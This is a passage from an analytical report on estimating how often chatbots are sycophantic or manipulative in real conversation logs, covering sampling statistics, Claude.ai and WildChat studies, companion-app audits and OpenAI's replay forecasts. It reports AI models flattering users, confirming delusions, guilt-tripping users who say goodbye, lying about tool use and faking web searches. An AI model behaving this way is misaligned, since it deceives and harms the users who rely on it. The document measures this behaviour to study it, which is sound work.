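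When Dobi and colleagues made the scores less informative, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true rate, but the intervals widened by 27% and then 63%. A bad score therefore reduces precision without biasing the result. On Pinterest's real platform, using the score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in a policy's prevalence from one week to the next.

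Most of Pinterest's sampling design would work for chat logs. A judge's score can serve as the risk score, and researchers can save each conversation's chance of selection so that others can check the weights. They can also estimate separate rates for many topics from one sample, as Pinterest does for countries and parts of the site. For a rate per conversation, they can leave out the number of views, because a private conversation has one reader. For a rate per reply, they could use the number of replies instead.

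Pinterest's labelling method is harder to apply to chatbot conversations. Pinterest can collect so many labels because they come from a language model, which it keeps accurate with written policies and expert-labelled examples. Language models are less reliable at judging sycophancy, so a chat study would rely on perhaps a few thousand human labels, and each one would affect the estimate more. When Pinterest's estimate jumps, experts recheck the violations that influence it most. The unflagged case in the earlier example should also be rechecked, since a labeller's mistake there would add 980 nonexistent cases to the estimate. But reviewers should also reread some of the 999 conversations labelled clean, because correcting only false positives would bias the estimated rate downward.

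### When people find no cases

If people label n random conversations and find no cases, the true rate is probably below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. With a true rate of p, the chance of finding no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. The rate is therefore probably below 1% if 300 labelled conversations contain no cases, and below 0.01% if 30,000 contain none. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is slightly higher, at about 3.7/n, because that interval leaves only 2.5% on each side.

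The rule of three matters most for large groups with low scores. Suppose researchers split the 980,000 unflagged conversations into 80,000 borderline ones and 900,000 that the judge scored as clearly fine. People label 800 of the clearly fine ones and find no cases. The usual formula gives this group a standard error of zero, but by the rule of three its rate could be as high as 0.375%, or 3,375 cases, which would add 0.34 percentage points to the rate for the whole log. Reducing that to 0.05 points would take 5,400 labels, again with no cases found.

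The rule assumes that labellers would recognise a case and that each conversation is an independent draw. Finding no cases in a thousand conversations with one user is much weaker evidence that the behaviour is rare than finding none in a thousand conversations with different users.

### Many messages from few people

Conversations with the same user tend to be alike because the user brings the same habits and concerns to each one. An interval that treats them as independent is too narrow. The design effect is the factor by which this similarity increases the variance:

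design effect = 1 + (b − 1) × ICC

Here b is the number of messages or conversations per user. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much more alike two messages or conversations from the same user are than two from different users. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if everything from one user has the same label. Dividing the total number of messages by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

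Moore and colleagues studied the delusional conversations of 19 people, who exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots, an average of 20,609 each. But one person's log has 121,415 messages and another's has 125. When users contribute such different amounts, b should be the sum of the squared message counts divided by the total number of messages, which is about 60,400 here. The table shows the effective sample size for several values of the ICC.

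| ICC | If all 19 had equal shares | With the actual shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,891 | 647 |
| 0.03 | 632 | 216 |
| 0.10 | 190 | 65 |
| 1 | 19 | 6.5 |

The ICC for sycophancy in these logs is unknown. *GEMCo* (2026) provides a rough guide, with measured values of 0.031 to 0.040 for labelled passages within the same counselling conversation. At 0.03, the design effect is about 1,800. If a behaviour appeared in 10% of the messages, the usual interval would be plus or minus 0.1 percentage points, and the corrected one would be plus or minus about 4 points. With only 19 people, the multiplier should also be about 2.1 instead of 1.96, which makes the corrected interval slightly wider. Anglin's simulations confirm that accurate intervals for such data require both adjustments.

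These wider intervals reflect the uncertainty in applying the results to other people like the 19 participants. The judge labelled every message from the 19, so the estimates for them can be wrong only because of labelling errors. Moore and colleagues therefore based the intervals for their main categories on differences between participants.

Public logs have the same problem in a milder form. Kireyev analysed one set of 36,410 WildChat conversations, 92.9% of which came from an IP address with more than one conversation in the set. When Kireyev estimated how refusals affect whether users continue a conversation, grouping conversations by address made one standard error 6.55 times as large. That was the most extreme result, and the factor for a sycophancy rate could be quite different. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers, so Kireyev could only group its near-identical prompts.

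Clustering matters less when people label a small random sample of a large log, since few users will appear twice. But flagged conversations may come disproportionately from a few heavy users or one script, so a sample of them can be more clustered than the log as a whole. A practical solution is to resample whole users at random many times, recalculate the rate each time, and use the spread of the results as the interval. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) recommends a similar procedure for single turns, resampling whole conversations because neighbouring turns depend on each other.

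### From conversations to users

You can't tell from a rate per conversation how many users a behaviour affects. Suppose 1,000 users have 20 conversations each, and 200 of those 20,000 conversations (1%) are manipulative. The share of users affected depends on how the 200 are spread across users.

| Spread of the 200 conversations | Users affected |
|---|---|
| One each for 200 users | 20% |
| At random, with the same 1% chance for every conversation | about 18% |
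| Four each for 50 users | 5% |
| All 20 conversations of 10 users | 1% |

These possibilities call for different responses, because the first suggests an occasional fault that any user might meet, while the last suggests that something about ten users, or how they use the chatbot, reliably triggers the behaviour. A random sample of 2,000 of these conversations would contain about 20 cases either way, so the rate alone couldn't distinguish the two. Recording which user each conversation came from would help, because the cases would come from about 20 users with the first spread and at most ten with the last. In a much larger log, few users would appear in such a sample twice, so this difference would mostly disappear.

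To estimate the share of affected users directly, researchers have to sample users and then examine their conversations. Dobi and colleagues describe a two-stage design of this kind for Pinterest but leave it to future work. Labelling only some of each user's conversations will miss some affected users. If one of a user's 20 conversations is manipulative and researchers label five at random, they have a 25% chance of finding it.

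A judge can read all 20 of a user's conversations, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm. With a specificity of 0.99 and independent errors, the judge would wrongly flag at least one conversation for 18% of users who had encountered no manipulation, about the same as the share affected in the second row of the table. With a specificity of 0.999, it would still do so for about 2% of them. Estimating the share of users affected therefore requires a far more specific judge than estimating the share of conversations affected, or people to check the flagged conversations before any user counts as affected.

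## What studies of real conversations have reported

Few researchers have been able to label a random sample of private conversations for anything like sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues did so with 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Their judge labelled 0.076% of them, about 1,140, as having severe potential for reality distortion, such as a chatbot confirming a delusion. Severe potential for value judgement distortion and for action distortion was less common, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

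### A random sample of Claude conversations

Nobody read these conversations, because Sharma and colleagues used Clio, a tool that Tamkin and colleagues built to describe how people use Claude without showing analysts individual conversations. A language model extracts attributes of each conversation, such as its topic and language. Clio then groups conversations with similar descriptions, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. At both stages, the model is instructed to leave out private details. Clio also discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes any summary that still contains private information. Analysing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49.

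Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is accurate enough to describe what people use a chatbot for, but its 6% error rate is about 80 times the 0.076% rate that Sharma and colleagues report. Their rates therefore depend on a separate judge that labelled conversations one at a time.

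A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales.

Rates varied widely by topic. The judge found moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic.

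Sharma and colleagues also describe the 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, about 0.5% of the sample. The most common cause was sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare, so the category is closer to sycophancy than readers might expect from its name. The distortion most often concerned what other people were thinking or feeling.

The judge found that in 0.048% of all conversations, the user showed signs of having actually adopted a distorted belief, for example by thanking Claude for opening their eyes. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate because many users who adopt such beliefs would not show these signs. But they had only a few confirmed examples to check the judge's labels against, so false alarms could also have raised the figure.

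### Whether the judge could measure a rate of 0.076%

The usual 95% confidence interval for the severe rate is about 0.072% to 0.080%, but it covers only chance variation in the sample, and the judge's mistakes could matter far more. Sharma and colleagues compared the judge's ratings of 50 conversations on seven scales with one person's ratings. The judge gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and was within one severity level 96% of the time.

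Agreement within one level can't establish a severe rate, because moderate and severe are one level apart. A judge that called every moderate conversation severe could still score 100%. Errors between these two levels also tend to inflate the severe rate, because there are more moderate cases to get wrong. Suppose there were really 6,060 moderate cases and 1,140 severe ones, and the judge put 10% of each group in the other. It would wrongly call 606 moderate conversations severe and miss 114 severe ones. The apparent severe rate would be 0.11% instead of 0.076%.

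The first filter reduces the risk of false alarms because it removed most of the traffic before the judge rated it. But if the judge wrongly rated even 0.5% of the remaining conversations as severe, about 550 of the 1,140 would be false alarms. To show that the false-positive rate was below 0.5%, people would have to label about 600 random conversations that passed the filter and weren't severe, and find that the judge had rated none of them severe. The actual test used 50 conversations from users who had submitted feedback, and the sample deliberately included extra severe cases. Having people read a few hundred of the flagged conversations would be a better check, but the study's privacy protections ruled that out.

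There is some evidence of false alarms on a related scale, which measures whether users treat the chatbot as an authority over them. Among the 539 conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined for this behaviour, the second most common pattern was the reverse, in which users made the chatbot call *them* "Master". The researchers attribute this to the judge's limitations.

The first filter also removed some real cases. On a separate set of 5,000 rated conversations, it removed 11.7% of those the full judge labeled moderate or severe for distortion. If it removed the same share of severe cases from the random sample, the severe rate would rise to 0.086%. This test treated the judge's labels as correct, so it can't detect cases that the judge also missed.

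Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise estimates. Severe cases, as they define them, were probably well under 1% of conversations, but their validation can't distinguish a true rate of 0.04% from one of 0.1%.

They also calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The calculation applies Claude's rate to other chatbots, although they expect rates to differ between companies. A chatbot used less for programming and more for personal conversation than Claude could easily have a higher rate.

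The assumed 100 million conversations a day is probably too low for ChatGPT. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* cites a figure of 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day in June 2025, which would mean 26 messages per conversation. If the average were five, there would be 520 million conversations a day and about 395,000 severe cases at Claude's rate. But if half of the judge's flags were false, the original estimate would fall to 38,000. A tiny percentage can still involve many conversations, but this calculation isn't a reliable count for any particular chatbot.

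### The rise in rated conversations during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They sampled more than 500,000 of these from late 2024 to late 2025 and assessed them with the same judge. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June, but stayed below 10%.

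The increase came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the rate rose gradually over several months, so the new models can't fully explain it. People also rated more conversations about high-risk topics, but that doesn't fully explain the increase either, because the rate also rose within those topics.

Signs of vulnerability among users increased too. People may have become more willing to discuss their problems with Claude, or more vulnerable people may have begun to submit ratings.

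A better model could raise the rate without treating vulnerable users any differently. Suppose people rate 1,000 conversations in a month, 600 of them to complain about mistakes, and 40 of the other 400 show potential for distortion. The rate is 4%. If a better model halves the number of complaints, the same 40 conversations make up 5.7% of the remaining 700.

The filter kept 7.35% of the random sample but 21.6% of the 5,000 rated conversations, which gives a rough idea of how unusual rated conversations are. If the two sets are otherwise comparable, conversations relevant enough to pass the filter were about 3.5 times as likely as others to be rated. A change in that ratio during 2025 could create a trend by itself. Anthropic could test this by applying the judge to rated and random conversations from the same months.

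Conversations with potential for distortion consistently received above-average approval across topics. This was true even when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, perhaps because people who believe what they were told have no reason to complain. Approval was well below average when users seemed to regret how they had acted on the chatbot's advice or judgement.

These ratings don't show that users would have preferred sycophancy to a franker reply, since each user saw only one version of the conversation. They also don't show whether people are more likely to submit a rating after a sycophantic conversation, which determines the bias in a log of rated conversations.

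### Sycophancy in requests for personal guidance

The 9% rate in Anthropic's guidance study is much higher than the rates Sharma and colleagues report, partly because it covers only requests for personal guidance. Filtering for unique users removed about 361,000 of the million sampled conversations, so heavy users of Claude count for less than they would in a rate for all traffic. If heavy users encounter more sycophancy, the rate among all guidance conversations would be higher than 9%.

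About a third of the sycophantic conversations were about relationships. This topic made up 12% of guidance conversations and had a sycophancy rate of 25%, so it contributed three percentage points to the overall rate of 9%. The average rate for all other topics was therefore about 6.8%. Spirituality had a higher rate than relationships, at 38%, but far fewer people asked about it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the conversations. Staff checked a small number of its labels on conversations that users had submitted with feedback, but the published summary doesn't include the model's sensitivity or specificity. Chance variation would move the 9% by only about 0.3 percentage points in either direction, but labelling errors could move it much further. If the model's sensitivity is 0.8, the corrected rate would be 10.1% with a specificity of 0.99 and 5.3% with a specificity of 0.95.

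Three of the study's percentages are hard to reconcile. Anthropic reports sycophancy in 18% of conversations where people pushed back, 9% of those where they didn't, and 9% overall. The overall rate should be an average of the first two, weighted by how often people pushed back. They did so in 21% of relationship conversations and in an average of 15% across other topics, or about 16% in total, so the overall rate should be about 10.4%.

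Rounding explains only part of the gap. Even if the first two rates were really 17.5% and 8.5%, the overall rate would be about 9.9%, which rounds to 10%. The 15% could be an average that weights all topics equally. If so, the overall rate would be lower if people pushed back less often in the largest topics. The 18% and 9% might also come from a slightly different set of conversations, but not from relationship conversations alone, because both are below the 25% rate for that topic. The discrepancy is small, but it is another reason not to treat the 9% as exact.

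The judge's errors also affect the estimate that at least about 0.5% of all the filtered conversations contain sycophancy. If the judge's specificity were 0.95, that minimum would fall to about 0.3%.

### Chat logs from 19 people who reported harm

Moore and colleagues report signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbot messages in their sample. They recruited participants between September 2025 and January 2026 through a survey about chatbots that might cause harm. They also received logs through the Human Line Project, which supports people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, and journalists referred some participants. Two people with very long histories supplied almost half of the messages.

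Where the researchers could identify the model, most conversations were with GPT-4o. The high rate may therefore partly reflect that model, as well as the people and the problems they discussed.

The paper also gives the figure inconsistently, as more than 80% in the text but more than 70% in the caption of the chart the text cites. The chart weights each participant equally, so the higher number may come from counting every message equally, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

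A message counts as sycophantic if the judge applies any of six codes, so the judge has six chances to raise a false alarm. When a code didn't fit a random message, the judge still applied it about 12% of the time, averaged over all 28 codes in the study. If that rate held for each sycophancy code and the errors were independent, the judge would label about 53% of messages with no sycophancy as sycophantic. The true figure is probably lower because errors on the same message are likely to overlap and some codes are easier to judge than others. Even so, false alarms could account for a substantial part of the 80%.

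Even with more accurate labels, the study would not give a rate for ordinary users, but it is useful for showing what happened in these cases. For example, chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of messages.

### WildChat and shared ChatGPT links

*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* reports a failure rate for ordinary public logs, but it counts many problems besides sycophancy, including confident mistakes and misunderstandings of what the user wanted. Claude Opus 4.6 found some kind of failure in 62,557 of 100,000 WildChat conversations. In 79% of those, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. The most common type was an abrupt, unexplained end to the conversation, which could also mean that the user got what they needed.

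Two AI judges agreed on 94% of the labels in a sample of 10,000 conversations when they read a short list of signals from each conversation instead of the conversation itself. Agreement was 86% when they read only the full conversation. The higher figure shows that the judges interpreted the list in similar ways, but an error in the list could have misled both. If the result about unnoticed failures is roughly right, though, user complaints would miss most problems.

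The Washington Post analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared publicly. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No*, the newspaper found about 17,500 answers that began with words such as "yes" or "correct", about ten times as many as began with "no" or "wrong".

ChatGPT may have been right to agree in many of those answers. If users are correct ten times out of eleven, an honest chatbot would also say "yes" ten times as often as "no". A measure of sycophancy should count only the times ChatGPT agreed with something false or unjustified. We also can't divide 17,500 by 47,000 to get a rate per conversation, because one conversation can contain several examples.

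The newspaper's sample also seems to differ from ordinary use in other ways. Gizmodo reports that about 10% of the shared conversations involved emotional discussion, while OpenAI has put the share at under 3% of messages. Counting conversations rather than messages could explain some of the gap, since one emotional conversation may contain many messages about other things. People may also be more likely to share emotional conversations.

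The choice of denominator can also change how two public logs compare. Biswas and Lin found that users questioned or disputed the chatbot in 30.3% of user replies in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat, counting only replies to a claim or recommendation that the user could check. As a share of all the user replies they labelled, the rates are 24.4% and 16.8%. ShareChat's rate is 1.2 times WildChat's by the first measure and almost 1.5 times by the second.

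One person checked 200 examples of each kind of response and agreed with the judge on 89% of the questions and 92% of the disputes. Biswas and Lin didn't measure how many cases the judge missed, so the true rates could be higher.

### Emotional reliance and manipulation

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment, which would be about 1.2 million of 800 million users. The estimate describes users' behaviour, so it can't be read as a rate of manipulation. Some of these users may have become attached to a chatbot that treated them well.

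OpenAI also estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by about 80%. The company doesn't say how common those replies were before or after the update. Across its mental health evaluations, experts agreed on which replies were acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases. If its system wrongly flagged 0.075% of users who showed no unusual attachment, half of the reported 0.15% would be false alarms. OpenAI expects its estimates to change as its definitions and methods improve, so a later figure might differ even if users' behavior stayed the same.

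No rate of manipulation appears to have been published from logs of ordinary users' conversations, though one may exist. Among the closest measures is a count by Sharma and colleagues of conversations in which users handed over important decisions to Claude, which users can do without being deceived or pressured. They found moderate or severe potential for distorting actions in 13,172 conversations, about 0.9% of the sample. A common example was Claude writing a complete message for a user to send to a partner.

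Moore and colleagues found that when a message expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. A chatbot could use affection to keep someone talking, but people who want a romantic conversation may stay longer anyway. The study can't separate these explanations.

An audit of companion apps does measure manipulation directly, in one narrow situation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how apps reply when a user says goodbye. It reports emotional manipulation in 37.4% of replies, including attempts to make the user feel guilty or afraid of missing something. The rates for individual apps varied widely:

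| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish with equal weight would lower it to 31.2%. Neither average reflects how many people use each app.

Two raters agreed on nearly all the replies, so the labels are probably more consistent than most labels for sycophancy. But the 37.4% rate applies only to replies to goodbyes. If users said goodbye in one conversation in ten, this kind of manipulation would occur in about 3.7% of conversations. Manipulation at other points would add to that. We can also infer little from the results about general assistants such as ChatGPT, which people mostly use for other purposes.

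### How much of the spread can be explained

The published percentages differ by a factor of more than a thousand, but they have different numerators and denominators.

| Study | Log | Numerator and label | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Random Claude.ai sample, December 2025 | About 1,140 with severe potential for reality distortion | 1,499,397 conversations | 0.076% |
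| Anthropic | Claude.ai sample filtered for unique users, March–April 2026 | About 3,400 with sycophancy | 37,657 guidance conversations | 9% |
| Moore and colleagues | 19 people who reported harm | Messages with any of six sycophancy codes | All chatbot messages | Over 80% |
| *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* | Filtered English WildChat | 62,557 with any failure | 100,000 conversations | 63% |
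| Washington Post, reported by Gizmodo | Publicly shared ChatGPT links | About 17,500 answers beginning with agreement | Not given (47,000 conversations) | None |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT traffic, 2025 | Users with signs of heightened attachment | Users active in a week | 0.15% |
| *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* | Audit of companion apps | 374 manipulative replies | 1,000 replies to goodbyes, five apps | 37.4% |

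Nearly all of the difference between the two Claude studies comes from their definitions and denominators. The 9% sycophancy rate in guidance conversations is about 118 times the 0.076% rate of severe reality distortion. Dividing the sycophantic guidance conversations by all 639,000 conversations, instead of just the guidance ones, lowers the sycophancy rate 17-fold, to 0.53%. Counting moderate as well as severe cases raises the reality distortion rate about sixfold, to 0.48%.

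The close match is partly luck. The studies used different definitions, covered different months, and treated repeat users differently. The guidance figure also leaves out sycophancy on other subjects. But the original gap doesn't mean that Claude became 118 times as sycophantic between December and April.

The effect of selection is harder to measure because researchers rarely apply the same labels to both a selected log and a random sample. In one comparison, rated conversations passed the filter used by Sharma and colleagues about three times as often as ordinary traffic did. The effect on sycophancy could be larger or smaller.

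Nobody knows how much of the 80% rate among people who reported harm comes from the choice of participants and how much from codes that also cover ordinary summaries and reassurance. Moore and colleagues have released their labelling tool, so other researchers could run it on GPT-4o conversations in WildChat. A rate near 80% there would suggest that the codes mostly capture GPT-4o's ordinary style, and a rate near 10% that the 19 people had very unusual conversations.

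## Replaying old logs with current models and checking the predictions

Public chat logs mostly record models that few people still use. Most of the replies in WildChat's first release came from GPT-3.5, so their sycophancy rate would reveal little about a current chatbot. But people still ask about quarrels, essays and business plans, and researchers can have a current model answer the old messages. This method, replay, takes five steps:

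1. Draw a random sample of conversations from the log and choose one user message in each.
2. Keep the conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
3. Have the current model write the next reply.
4. Have a judge label that reply, ignoring the earlier ones.
5. Use the share of flagged replies as a forecast of the rate in the model's real conversations.

OpenAI researchers tested replay in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used it to forecast how often a new model would misbehave, then ran the same judge on the model's real conversations to check the forecast. Outside researchers can follow the five steps but can't do this final check.

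Replay also makes it harder for a model to distinguish a test from real use. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real or as tests, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For conventional evaluations, the share was at least 98.9%.

### Forecasts from OpenAI's own traffic

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, they had it answer messages from conversations with GPT-5.2. GPT-5 Thinking then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

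They measured accuracy by multiplicative error, which is the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller:

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 across all the forecasts, where the error is the factor by which a forecast is too high or too low. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5, and a perfect forecast has an error of 1. The researchers added half a case to each count to avoid dividing by zero when a behaviour never appears.

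The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
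| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The forecast of a threefold rise in lying about tools was very accurate. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Emotional reliance, one of the categories closest to this report's subject, became two and a half times as common, although the forecast implied a slight fall.

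Replay was much better than a benchmark of difficult prompts at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. It got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and both methods applied, while the benchmark got 7 right. But for predicting the rates themselves, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 was about as accurate overall as replay. Replay beat that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed most. Outside researchers can't use the previous model's rate as their prediction because they don't know it.

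The researchers finalized their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the actual rates, but after the model's release and after improving their method. They later corrected two mistakes, both of which had made replay look too good compared with the alternatives.

GPT-5.4 also replayed its own conversations as a test of where the errors came from. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any gap between the replayed and actual rates had to come from chance or from differences between the test system and the live product. These differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest error would have been about 2.5.

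The test system has since improved. In a similar check with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports median errors of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deceiving users. But OpenAI had changed its method too much to fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast harassment in 56 of every 100,000 replies by that model. The later card forecasts 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but finds no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of the drop probably comes from changes in measurement or in the sampled conversations.

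### Forecasts from WildChat

The researchers also had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 random WildChat conversations. The mean error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent traffic, and the average error was below three for most behaviours. That is a good result for conversations that were about two years old and came from visitors to a free website.

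WildChat was less reliable for comparing models. Replaying its conversations correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of those models probably had nearly equal rates, which would be hard to rank by any method. Even so, a lower sycophancy rate on replayed conversations would be only weak evidence that one model is less sycophantic than another.

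Sheahan and Carroll, who also worked on the paper, extended the WildChat analysis to two more models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, in their companion post. They found that 95% of the predictions were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the actual rate, or a factor of about 11 in either direction. For a forecast of 100 per 100,000, that range is about 9 to 1,100.

Replaying WildChat conversations with a current model can still reveal faults that the original models didn't have. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, long after the WildChat conversations took place, but GPT-5.1 did it about as often in the replays as in real use. Replays could reveal a current model's new style of flattery in the same way.

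Outside researchers usually can't see a model's reasoning, the text it writes before its reply. OpenAI's judge used this text to detect misaligned behaviour. Without it, the mean error for these behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1 in the paper, a difference that could be due to chance, and from 3.6 to 4.0 in the post. The error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. Sycophancy could be similarly hard to judge without the reasoning. A model might write in its reasoning that a business plan is hopeless and then praise the plan in its reply, and a judge that saw only the reply would miss the contradiction.

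Sheahan and Carroll attribute the differences between the paper's figures and theirs to the two extra models. The lists of behaviours also differ slightly. The paper tracks sexual content involving minors and signs that the model thinks it is being tested, while the post tracks biological risk instead.

The post also reports that errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours involving tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. This is hard to reconcile with the mean error of 3.6 for all eight misaligned behaviours, including these six. An error can't be below 1, so the six would have to average at least 37, and all eight at least 28. The 37 may come from a few very large errors, and the 3.6 may be a kind of average that gives such errors less weight.

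WildChat is poor evidence of how models use tools because its conversations contain little tool use. OpenAI can replay its employees' coding sessions by having another model simulate the tools, with access to the original code and tool responses, but WildChat has no such records. This limitation matters more for studying a chatbot that praises a user's code after claiming to have tested it than for studying sycophancy in ordinary advice.

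### What the check against real traffic did not cover

Neither the paper nor the post tracks sycophancy. The paper mentions manipulation only as part of emotional reliance, which it defines as encouraging "harmful dependency, exclusivity, or manipulation" in the relationship between user and chatbot. A chatbot that pressures someone to buy a subscription might not count under this definition. OpenAI has already measured changes in sycophancy on real replies for GPT-5. To test sycophancy directly in replayed WildChat conversations, it would only need to run the same judge on them.

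The tests are also weak evidence that the labels were right, because the same judge produced the forecast and the actual rate. If the judge doubled both rates, they could still match exactly. False alarms in both sets of replies can also make a bad forecast look more accurate. Suppose 0.1% of replayed replies and 0.4% of real ones are sycophantic, and the judge catches every case but wrongly flags 1% of the other replies. It will report rates of about 1.1% and 1.4%, so the forecast will appear too low by a factor of about 1.3 when the true factor is 4.

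The real traffic was also incomplete, because it came only from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. The researchers excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attachments, and use through the API. If both this traffic and WildChat lack people's most private conversations, the rates found in each can agree and still not hold for users overall.

The WildChat results may not apply to other companies' chatbots. The paper points out that WildChat contains conversations with older OpenAI models, which might make it better at predicting the behaviour of newer OpenAI models. The most recent model the researchers checked against real traffic was GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has since released several others, including GPT-6 Astra.

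For the post, Sheahan and Carroll ran WildChat through the same safety systems that OpenAI uses in its live product. An outside researcher replaying it through the API would be testing a different setup. Klem and Peters found large differences in sycophancy between APIs and consumer apps, so the researcher's errors could be larger than OpenAI's.

### Flattery that builds over several replies

Replay tests one new reply in a conversation that another model helped to shape. Suppose someone tells GPT-3.5 that they have discovered a new law of physics, and it recommends checking the idea with a physicist. The person thanks it and asks how to write to one. A current model answering that last message will probably just help with the letter. If it had answered from the start, it might have called the discovery brilliant, and the person might have spent another fifty messages, none of them in the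 log, developing the theory.

The old model's replies can also influence the new model directly. In an invented example, a chatbot flatters the user in 2% of its replies if its previous reply was not flattering, and in 80% if it was. The chance of flattery is 2% for the first reply in a conversation and 3.6% for the second, and it approaches 9% as the conversation continues.

The replayed rate would depend on how often the old model in the log flattered users. If it never did, the replayed rate would be 2%, however long the conversations were. If a fifth of its replies were flattering, replaying later messages would give 17.6%. Neither figure is close to the chatbot's own long-run rate of 9%.

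Replaying only the first message of each conversation would remove the old model's influence, but it would also miss any flattery that builds up later. WildChat already has few long conversations. In the sample that Sheahan and Carroll used, about 67% had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Replaying only the last reply also gives a long conversation the same weight as a short one, even though the long one contains more replies.

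OpenAI replays only one reply because preliminary experiments with several did not meaningfully improve its forecasts, which is some evidence that the old model's influence is usually small. But most of the behaviours OpenAI tracks, such as helping with a crime or inventing a search result, can occur in a single reply, while sycophancy and emotional reliance may depend more on earlier turns. The replayed conversations were also with a fairly recent OpenAI model, whose replies were probably more like the new model's than GPT-3.5's are.

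Researchers could check for this problem by comparing replays in which the old model had flattered the user with replays in which it had not. If the new model is much more sycophantic after flattery, its overall rate of sycophancy will depend heavily on the old replies. People who received flattery may also have asked different questions, so the comparison is imperfect.

A language model can also play the user, so that the conversation develops in response to the new model. OpenAI does this for emotional reliance, using deliberately difficult simulated users, and reports the share of replies that comply with its policies. GPT-5.2 scored 95.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 98.5%. In real traffic, though, the rate of replies that encouraged emotional reliance rose from 12.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 32.1 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4.

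OpenAI may have updated the models between the two measurements, so the results don't necessarily conflict. But they show why a better score with simulated users can't replace measuring the rate among real ones. Tests with simulated users are more useful for learning how a model behaves under sustained emotional pressure, which a WildChat replay rarely involves.

### Comparing models from different companies

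Anyone can replay the same public messages with several companies' models, which would be difficult with private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts through their APIs. They then had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned, instead of using OpenAI's categories, because companies have different rules about acceptable content.

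Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations lasting several turns. The two sets of results ranked the models in the same order in 53 of the 55 pairs.

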